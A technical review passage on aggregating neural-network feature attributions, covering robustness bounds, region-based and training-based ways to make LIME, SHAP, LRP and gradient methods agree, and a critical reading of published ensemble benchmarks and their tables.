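The formula for robustness should subtract the distance between the changes in the methods' scores, but the theorem printed in *Provably Better Explanations* subtracts the distance between the scores themselves. Suppose two methods each always return the same fixed list of scores. Both are perfectly robust, and so is their average, but if the lists differ, the printed formula gives the average a negative squared error, which is impossible. With the formula corrected, it still follows that the average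 is at least as robust as the typical method.

The average can even be more robust than the best method. For example, if one method's score rises by 0.1 and the other's falls by 0.1, the changes cancel out. But in the experiments in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), the aggregate's robustness stayed within the range of the individual methods' robustness. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) reports the same pattern for explanations of three different models. Both results depend on how the papers score robustness, so they aren't general limits.

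### What an average of different quantities means

The guarantee needs a single target, and the methods may not have one. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some explain better than others. They sort the methods by what they measure:

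- The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature.
- Gradient times input and LRP measure a contribution relative to a built-in reference, such as zero.
- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure a contribution relative to a baseline that the user chooses.
- Shapley-based methods measure a contribution relative to the average prediction.

One simulated feature, X₂, averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. When X₂ is 2, an accurate model's gradient with respect to X₂ is 1. The contribution of X₂ is 2 if measured from a baseline of zero, and 0 if measured from its average.

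Averaging the gradient with the contribution relative to zero gives 1.5, a number with no clear meaning. If X₂ is a length and its units change from metres to centimetres, the gradient falls from 1 to 0.01 but the contribution remains 2, so the average falls to 1.005. A ranking based on such averages could therefore change with the units even though the model's predictions stay the same.

Averaging the two contributions is less arbitrary. The result, 1, is the contribution relative to a baseline of 1, halfway between the two baselines. The user could have chosen this third baseline directly.

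In the ReLU example, the average of SHAP and LRP also has a meaning, because its scores of (0.75, 0.75, 0.8) happen to equal those of LIME with r = ⅓, a setting under which each of the other features is present three quarters of the time. The scores differ if three features interact, as in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), where the average gives each of them 0.67 and the same LIME setting gives 0.56.

One argument for averaging is that the methods don't need to share a definition if the combination has a stated purpose. In the table above, an equally weighted average was better than SHAP or LRP at predicting how far the output drops when random features are hidden. For that purpose, the averaged scores are meaningful because anyone can check their predictions.

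One weakness of this reply is that no weighted average can beat the attribution that Rawal and colleagues showed how to derive for a given faithfulness measure. The remaining argument for combining methods is that it requires fewer runs of the model. Fitting an attribution directly to a photograph means estimating about 50,000 pixel scores, whereas combining three methods means choosing three weights that sum to one. A few hundred runs might be enough to choose the weights, but would be far too few to fit the pixel scores.

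### Dividing the inputs into regions

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions of the input space where the methods agree, rather than merging their scores. It traces disagreement to differences in how methods divide the credit for interactions between features and in whether they fill in missing features from the marginal or the conditional distribution.

Their example model is f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ is 1 or −1 equally often. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and missing features take their values from random rows of the data. Adding x₁ when no other feature is known changes the expected output by 0, while adding it when all the others are known raises the output by 3. The Shapley value is halfway between these, at 1.5. If the random rows come only from cases where x₂ is 1, all three numbers are 3.

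GRANITE finds such regions with a decision tree:

1. Take a sample of inputs and compute both attributions for each.
2. For every candidate split, such as working days against days off, recompute the attributions on each side, using only that side's rows as the baseline.
3. Keep the split that leaves the least total disagreement, and repeat within each side.
4. Stop at a maximum depth or when a region would contain too few inputs, and undo splits that gained little.

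Herbinger and colleagues used hourly bike rental records to compare each feature's effect alone with its effect when all the other features are known. For a gradient-boosted model, one level of splits left 30% of the original disagreement between the two effects on test data, two levels left 12% and three levels left 4%. Reducing this disagreement also brings Shapley values closer to both effects.

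The methods agree more because GRANITE changes the baseline. In the example, x₂ has a Shapley value of 1.5 over the whole dataset but 0 in the region where x₂ is always 1. Its importance now appears in the description of the region instead of the scores, so a user has to read both.

Smaller regions also reduce disagreement trivially, by shrinking the scores. If every region contained a single input, the baseline would equal the input, every score would be zero and all the methods would agree perfectly. GRANITE prevents this extreme by requiring at least 20 inputs per region by default, but the percentages don't show how much of the decline in disagreement comes from smaller scores.

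GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as bike use does between working days and days off. When effects change smoothly, it may need too many regions for the explanation to be readable. It also doesn't cover disagreements that come from LRP's rules, because these disagreements can depend on how a network computes its output, and dividing the inputs into regions can't remove that dependence.

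### Training a model for agreement

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. Their method, PEAR, adds a penalty for disagreement between two attribution methods during training. In effect, the network minimizes

(1 − λ) · prediction loss − λ · [μ · Spearman correlation + (1 − μ) · Pearson correlation]

Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would train the methods to disagree. This is probably a misprint, because agreement rises in its results.

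The attribution methods in the penalty must be differentiable for training, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On California house price data, the pairwise rank agreement between these two rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement also rose between methods not in the penalty, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On an electricity dataset, the network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

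To check whether the methods agreed because their scores had become uninformative, the researchers added random features to the electricity data. LIME ranked at least one of these among its top five features for 11.8% of inputs before the extra training and 9.1% afterwards, so the agreement didn't come from highlighting noise. The test can't show that the ranking of the real features is faithful.

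PEAR made the networks more nearly linear, which theory suggests should make some methods agree more. But networks made more linear by weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, gained hardly any agreement. Linearity isn't enough because the methods' scores can still be in different units, as in the earlier linear example.

A developer who hasn't yet trained the final model can use PEAR, but an auditor can't, because retraining the network would produce a different model from the one under investigation.

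### Keeping the explanations separate

The alternative to averaging is to report each attribution with what it measures, its baseline and its feature unit. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. If so, averaging the explanations doesn't settle that question.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, accepts that methods may measure different things and concludes that researchers should test several. It reports that stability varied by only 1.3% between methods for the image network DenseNet201 but worsened by 17.3% for another network, InceptionV3. Averaging the results for InceptionV3 would have hidden that difference.

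Averaging can also lose information that the separate scores carry. In the ReLU example, the gap between SHAP's 0.5 and basic LRP's 1 for x₁ reveals the interaction with another feature, which a reader couldn't detect from the average of 0.75 alone.

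## What experiments on combined explanations found

Combined explanations usually beat the average performance of their component methods, as theory predicts. They beat the best component method, which is the test of whether the methods complement each other, less often and by smaller margins.

### Averages that beat every member

Rieger and Hansen averaged the explanations from five gradient-based methods: the gradient itself, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. They tested the average on five ImageNet networks with IROF, the test that removes whole superpixels, where a higher score is better. They also tested LIME for comparison but did not include it in the average.

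| Network | Average of the five | Best of the five | Plain mean (AGG-Mean) | AGG-Var | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 74.0 |
| ResNet101 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 67.6 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 66.7 |
| VGG19 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 73.4 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 74.0 |

The plain mean of the explanations scores 2.9 to 4.2 points above the individual methods' average and 0 to 3.3 points above the best method. AGG-Var, which lowers the scores that differ between methods, adds at most half a point. On ResNet50, the plain mean only ties with Guided Backpropagation, although the paper says that both aggregates surpass every method on every network.

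This is good evidence that gradient methods can complement each other, at least on ResNet101. The comparison understates the benefit for someone who wants one method for all networks, because the best single method varies by network. Grad-CAM is best on three, Guided Backpropagation on ResNet50 and SmoothGrad on Xception. Over all five networks, Grad-CAM has the highest average of any single method, 78.9, but the plain mean averages 81.0.

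On small images, averaging explanations did not consistently beat the best single method. *Aggregating explainability methods for neural networks stabilizes explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019), the first version of the study, averaged four methods, not including Integrated Gradients. The average beat every single method on handwritten digits but only matched the best one on pictures of clothing. The later version added Integrated Gradients, and its average ranked first on clothing and tied for first with Guided Backpropagation on digits. Rieger and Hansen suggest that averaging helps less on easy tasks such as digits, but in their first version it helped more on digits than on clothing. The choice of methods in the average may matter as much as the task.

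They also report that an average of LRP and two gradient methods was harder to manipulate on purpose than any single method.

### Good on several measures, best on few

Borisov, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, combined seven explanation methods, including LIME and GradientSHAP, using a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that finds patterns in data without labels. The network has one input per method and a single hidden unit that represents whether a pixel matters. It learns how much weight to give each method from how the methods agree. The ensemble also includes the photograph itself as an eighth member, with its pixel values used as scores.

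These are the results for a ResNet-18 on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset:

| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | IROF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven methods | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Plain mean | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
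| AGG-Var | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Boltzmann machine | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The Boltzmann machine ensemble beats the average method on all three measures but doesn't beat the best method on any of them. LIME beats it on insertion and ties with it on IROF, and Integrated Gradients ties with it on deletion. The paper's claim that the ensemble outperforms popular attribution methods is therefore too strong. The ensemble does balance the measures better. It matches or beats Integrated Gradients on all three, and compared with LIME, its insertion score is 0.04 worse and its deletion score is 0.04 better. For someone who cares about insertion and deletion equally, LIME alone is about as good.

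LIME's ranking in this table also conflicts with its ranking in the previous one. On ImageNet, it had the lowest score on three of five networks and was the only method that failed to beat an edge detector. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels instead of about 50,000, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different software and settings. A method that improves an ensemble in one study may therefore weaken it in another.

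Mahlau and Nolde (2022) found a similar trade-off in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*. They combined SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (the GradientSHAP algorithm), Grad-CAM and the newer heatmap methods PolyCAM, iGOS++ and RISE, which covers random parts of the image. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the plain mean of the seven explanations beat every individual method on insertion. Three methods beat the mean on deletion but did much worse on insertion.

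Mahlau and Nolde also tried the Boltzmann machine. It scored slightly higher than the plain mean on ImageNet insertion (0.383 against 0.381) and clearly lower on traffic signs (0.631 against 0.674). They could not reproduce the large improvement in deletion that Borisov and colleagues reported.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues come closest to combining LIME, SHAP and LRP. Their twelve methods include LIME, KernelSHAP and gradient times input. On a ReLU network such as their ResNet-18, gradient times input is in effect LRP's basic rule, which produces noisy explanations. The researchers used 500 photographs and kept a fifth of them for testing.

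| | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Similarity to another class's map (lower is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve methods | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.720 |
| Mean after standardization | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.790 |
| Autoweighted | 0.024 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.760 |
| SupervisedXAI | 0.102 | 0.735 | 0.227 | 0.810 |

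The standardized mean beats the average of the twelve methods by a wide margin in all four columns. But Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues add that in every category of measure, at least one of the twelve beat the ensembles, and it was a different method each time. The paper reports only the average of the twelve, so readers can't tell by how much the ensembles lost, or whether LIME or KernelSHAP was among the methods that beat them.

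Autoweighted, which Bobek and colleagues proposed in 2021 for SHAP, LIME and Anchors, gave no better pixel-flipping score than the unweighted mean. SupervisedXAI, which learns from human outlines of the objects, had twice the pixel-flipping error of the average method. Its heatmaps were brightest in the middle of the picture and close to zero at the edges. That may account for its good pointing score, since photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

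### SHAP with LIME and Anchors on tables

The results on tables give little reason to add other methods to SHAP. Chatterjee and colleagues merged the rankings of LIME, SHAP and Anchors for random forests on five datasets, with up to ten cases from each. For every case, they ranked the three methods and the aggregate from 1 (best) to 4. These are the average ranks for faithfulness, with TOPSIS weights:

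| Dataset | Aggregate | SHAP | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Taiwan credit | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| PAKDD credit | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Student depression | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The aggregate ranks first outright only on the breast cancer data, where it leads by 0.1. On the PAKDD data it ties for last, so it misses the paper's modest goal of avoiding the worst value. With a second weighting scheme, it again ranks first outright on one of the five datasets. None of the differences in faithfulness between the aggregate and SHAP is statistically significant, though a test on ten cases could detect only a large difference.

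The results on stability are clearer. The test refits each explainer on slightly altered training data and checks whether the features keep the same ranking. SHAP's average stability rank was 1.0 on four datasets and 1.1 on the fifth, while the aggregate's ranged from 2.0 to 3.0. Merging SHAP with LIME and Anchors reduced stability without measurably improving faithfulness. However, the test may favor SHAP, because a SHAP algorithm that uses no baseline rows, such as one version of TreeSHAP, would pass it automatically.

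The aggregate did better on complexity, but this measure has a flaw. For d features, it is

(Σ 1/Rᵢ) · log(d + 1) · (1 + ½ · standard deviation of the ranks)

where Rᵢ is the rank of feature i. A ranking without ties always uses the ranks 1 to d once each, so every such ranking gets the same value, whatever the order. Only ties can make a difference. When Chatterjee and colleagues merged the same kinds of explanation with another voting rule, the aggregate had the worst average complexity rank on all five datasets.

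### What weak methods do to an ensemble

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues showed that a poor method can make a combination perform worse than its best member. They combined ten methods, including GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP but not LIME, to find the 20 most important patches of an image, each 14 × 14 pixels. They tested the selection by replacing those patches with the dataset's average and measuring the network's remaining accuracy.

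The experiments combined explanations using a plain mean and four voting rules. In a Borda count, each method gives points to each patch according to the patch's rank. Reciprocal rank fusion adds up values close to 1/rank, so high ranks count for more. The Schulze and Kemeny–Young rules use head-to-head comparisons between patches. The table leaves out Kemeny–Young, which did about as well as Borda when all ten methods were included. Lower values are better in every column.

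| | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same prediction | Skin images, accuracy | Skin images, same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain mean | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, all ten | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Rank fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Schulze, all ten | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
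| Rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The plain mean does worse than the best single method in all four columns, and voting with all ten methods does worse in most cases. Filtered votes beat the best method by 0.03 or 0.04 on accuracy, but on ImageNet every combination changes fewer predictions than the best single method. The ImageNet result may rest on a misprint, because in every other row for these two datasets the second figure is 0.06 to 0.12 higher than the first, so a value around 0.41 would fit the pattern better than 0.34.

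The filter is based on voting theory, which gives guarantees for these voting rules if each method's ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking and large deviations from it are exponentially rarer than small ones. Xu and colleagues therefore kept only the top few explanations, few enough that the deviations fit an exponential curve. They measured deviations from the combined ranking because the true ranking is unknown.

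The paper concludes that an ensemble succeeds when the methods fit this noise model. But selecting methods by fit also removes the weakest ones, and that alone could explain the gain. A fair control would keep the same number of methods but choose them by performance instead of fit.

Combining explanations did not always improve robustness either. Adding salt-and-pepper noise to the skin images changed the accuracy score of the best single method by 0.033 and the scores of the combinations by 0.063 to 0.131.

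Mahlau and Nolde tested the effect of weak methods more directly by adding methods one at a time, from best to worst. The insertion score got worse when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh methods, and the deletion score was best with only two. The losses were small, and they still recommend using all seven because finding the best subset takes work. This is reasonable advice for someone who can't test the methods, but it means no longer claiming that every method contributes.

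Weighting methods by quality could reduce the influence of weak ones. Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* summarizes AGREE, a procedure that weights each method by its robustness. An earlier version weighted methods by how alike their explanations were for similar cases, which Pirie now considers too indirect a measure of quality. The robustness-weighted mean and the plain mean did best on infidelity, which measures an explanation's error in predicting how the model's output changes when the input does. Both beat the single most robust explanation, but the summary gives no figures. The most robust explanation may not be the most faithful, so this result doesn't show that either mean beats the best single method.

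### Settings tuned on the final measure

For several ensembles, the researchers chose weights or settings with the same measure they later used to judge the result, which gave those ensembles an advantage that a new user wouldn't have.

Chatterjee and colleagues provide the clearest example, because they used the same three measures to set the weights for each prediction and to judge the resulting aggregate. Their negative result is more convincing because the aggregate failed to beat SHAP despite this advantage. Bhatt and colleagues designed their ensemble to minimize sensitivity to small changes in the input, so low sensitivity is not evidence in its favor. The per-prediction weights in *Provably Better Explanations* require the same caution.

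Sometimes a combination is tuned to the evaluation measure in a less obvious way. Nothing in a Boltzmann machine itself shows whether its hidden unit stands for important or unimportant pixels, so its map may come out reversed. One version by Borisov and colleagues computes both maps and keeps the one that does better on the chosen measure. This improved the insertion and deletion scores by 0.01 each over the version in the table above, which checks the direction against the plain mean. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues compared twelve combinations of normalization and averaging, then presented the two most promising with the same scores they had used to choose them.

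Rieger and Hansen report a similar case from a test on 90 photographs in which people had marked the relevant parts. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM matched the marks best, so the researchers averaged just these two, and the average matched better than either method alone on the same photographs. The average of all five methods matched the marks about as well as the best single method.

Mahlau and Nolde did this better than the others. Their best combination takes the mean of the methods' explanations and subtracts half their standard deviation. They tuned that fraction on ImageNet, where the subtraction raised the insertion score from 0.381 to 0.390, and then used it unchanged on traffic signs, where the score rose from 0.674 to 0.680. The relative gain over the plain mean was 2.3% on ImageNet and 0.9% on traffic signs, so less than half of it carried over.

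The same objection applies to the single method that the ensemble is compared with. The "best single method" is usually the one that performed best on the test images, which nobody could have known beforehand. This hardly matters with thousands of images, because the winner's lead is mostly real, but with ten cases it can noticeably exaggerate how good the single method is. A fair study would choose both the ensemble and the single method on one set of images and compare them on another.

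### One method averaged over noisy copies

An ensemble might outperform a single method only because averaging reduces noise. Averaging one method's scores over altered copies of the input also reduces noise. Binder and colleagues analyse such averages for LRP, using copies with added noise or altered colors. If the copies are independent, the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so using four times as many copies halves it.

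This makes noisy copies a useful control. Averaging a method's explanations over them can reduce the error that varies between copies, but not an error the method makes on every copy, such as missing a black object because the baseline is black. If LRP averaged over copies does as well as an ensemble that contains LRP, the ensemble probably added only smoothing. If the ensemble still does better with the same amount of compute, the other methods must contribute something that LRP lacks.

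Most of the image studies include a partial version of this control, because SmoothGrad is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image. In Rieger and Hansen's experiment, SmoothGrad scored 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than the gradient, and the plain mean of all five methods scored 1.7 to 3.4 points higher than SmoothGrad, so smoothing the gradient doesn't account for all of the gain. Mahlau and Nolde's plain mean also beat SmoothGrad on insertion, even though SmoothGrad used 256 copies.

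But on most networks the best single method was Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, and nobody smoothed those. If smoothing had raised Guided Backpropagation's score on ResNet50 by 1.3 points, as it did for the gradient, the score would have reached 82.2 and beaten both aggregates. It might not have gained that much, because smoothing doesn't help every method on every measure. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad scored better than the gradient on insertion (0.60 against 0.50) but slightly worse on deletion and IROF.

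The choice of LRP rule affects how practical the control is. Under the z-plus rule, Binder and colleagues' bound on the number of copies does not grow with the network's depth, but with α = 2 and β = 1 it grows sixteenfold with every layer. This is because each layer quadruples the possible range of the scores, and the number of copies depends on the square of that range. Real maps probably stabilize with far fewer copies than this worst case, but a researcher would have to check by comparing two independent averages.

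The equivalent control for an average of LIME and KernelSHAP is KernelSHAP with twice as many masks, since adding masks also reduces noise. The average has to beat this control to show that LIME adds anything. None of the experiments above made this comparison.

### What the combination costs

Published times for ensembles often omit the time needed to compute the explanations being combined. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues report about 0.1 seconds for their standardized mean and 49 seconds for Autoweighted, but these times cover only the combining step. The twelve explanations being combined include those from LIME, KernelSHAP and another sampling method for Shapley values, which normally take far longer to compute than an average.

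The settings Mahlau and Nolde list allow a rough count of model runs per image. RISE runs the model on 5,000 masked images. Expected Gradients needs 600 gradients if each of its 20 samples uses all 30 steps, SmoothGrad needs 256 and Integrated Gradients 30. Counting each gradient as one run, the total is almost 5,900 without Grad-CAM, PolyCAM and iGOS++. RISE accounts for 85% of these runs, so the ensemble adds little computation for someone who already uses RISE, but it takes nearly 200 times as many runs as Integrated Gradients alone.

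Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their procedure takes as long as running SHAP several times. The stability test alone needs a second set of explanations from refitted explainers. In the image studies, no comparison gave the best single method as many runs as the ensemble, so part of any gain may come from extra computing.

### Combining explanations of several models

*Beyond single-model XAI* averages explanations across models instead of across methods. It trains a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network on the same table, explains each with a method suited to it, and averages the three attributions. If one model predicts the opposite class, the paper flips the sign of that model's scores before averaging so that all three attributions refer to the same class.

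The averaged explanation can show which features matter to several models that predict about equally well, which is information about the data more than about any one model. It is unsuitable for auditing a model in use. If a bank makes a decision with the neural network alone, two thirds of the averaged explanation describes models that had no part in that decision.

### LIME, SHAP and LRP in one explanation

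The strongest evidence that explanation methods complement each other comes from gradient methods on photographs, where a plain mean of the explanations beat the best single method on four of five networks. For ensembles that include LIME or a SHAP algorithm, the gain is mostly a better balance between measures. On CIFAR-10, LIME did well on insertion and Integrated Gradients on deletion, and one combination nearly matched each of them on its stronger measure. None of these experiments removed one method from the ensemble and repeated the test, so they can't show how much LIME or GradientSHAP contributed.

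LIME and SHAP seem redundant in two settings. In the comparison by Krishna and colleagues, they ranked large superpixels almost identically, so averaging them would add little there. On tabular data, merging SHAP with LIME and Anchors brought no measurable gain in faithfulness. The tabular results are weaker evidence because the samples were tiny and Anchors may have lowered the combined explanation's faithfulness.

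There is little evidence on combinations that include LRP. The ensembles tested for faithfulness contain at most its basic rule, under the name of gradient times input. None combines LIME or KernelSHAP with LRP's gamma rule, which did very well in the tuned comparison on photographs. Combining LRP with KernelSHAP might help, because their strengths and weaknesses across faithfulness measures were nearly unrelated once one measure was left out. But any gain may be small, because LRP clearly beat KernelSHAP in the removal tests, and the more two methods differ in quality, the more their errors must differ for an average to beat the better one.

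An experiment that gives LRP alone as much computing time as the combination could settle much of this. On the image transformer ViT-B/16, one KernelSHAP explanation takes about as long as 84 runs of LRP's gamma rule. A researcher could choose the weights for LRP and KernelSHAP on validation images, then compare their weighted average on new images with LRP averaged over 85 noisy copies of each image. KernelSHAP would be worth its computing time only if the weighted average did better, preferably on a measure that wasn't used to choose the weights.
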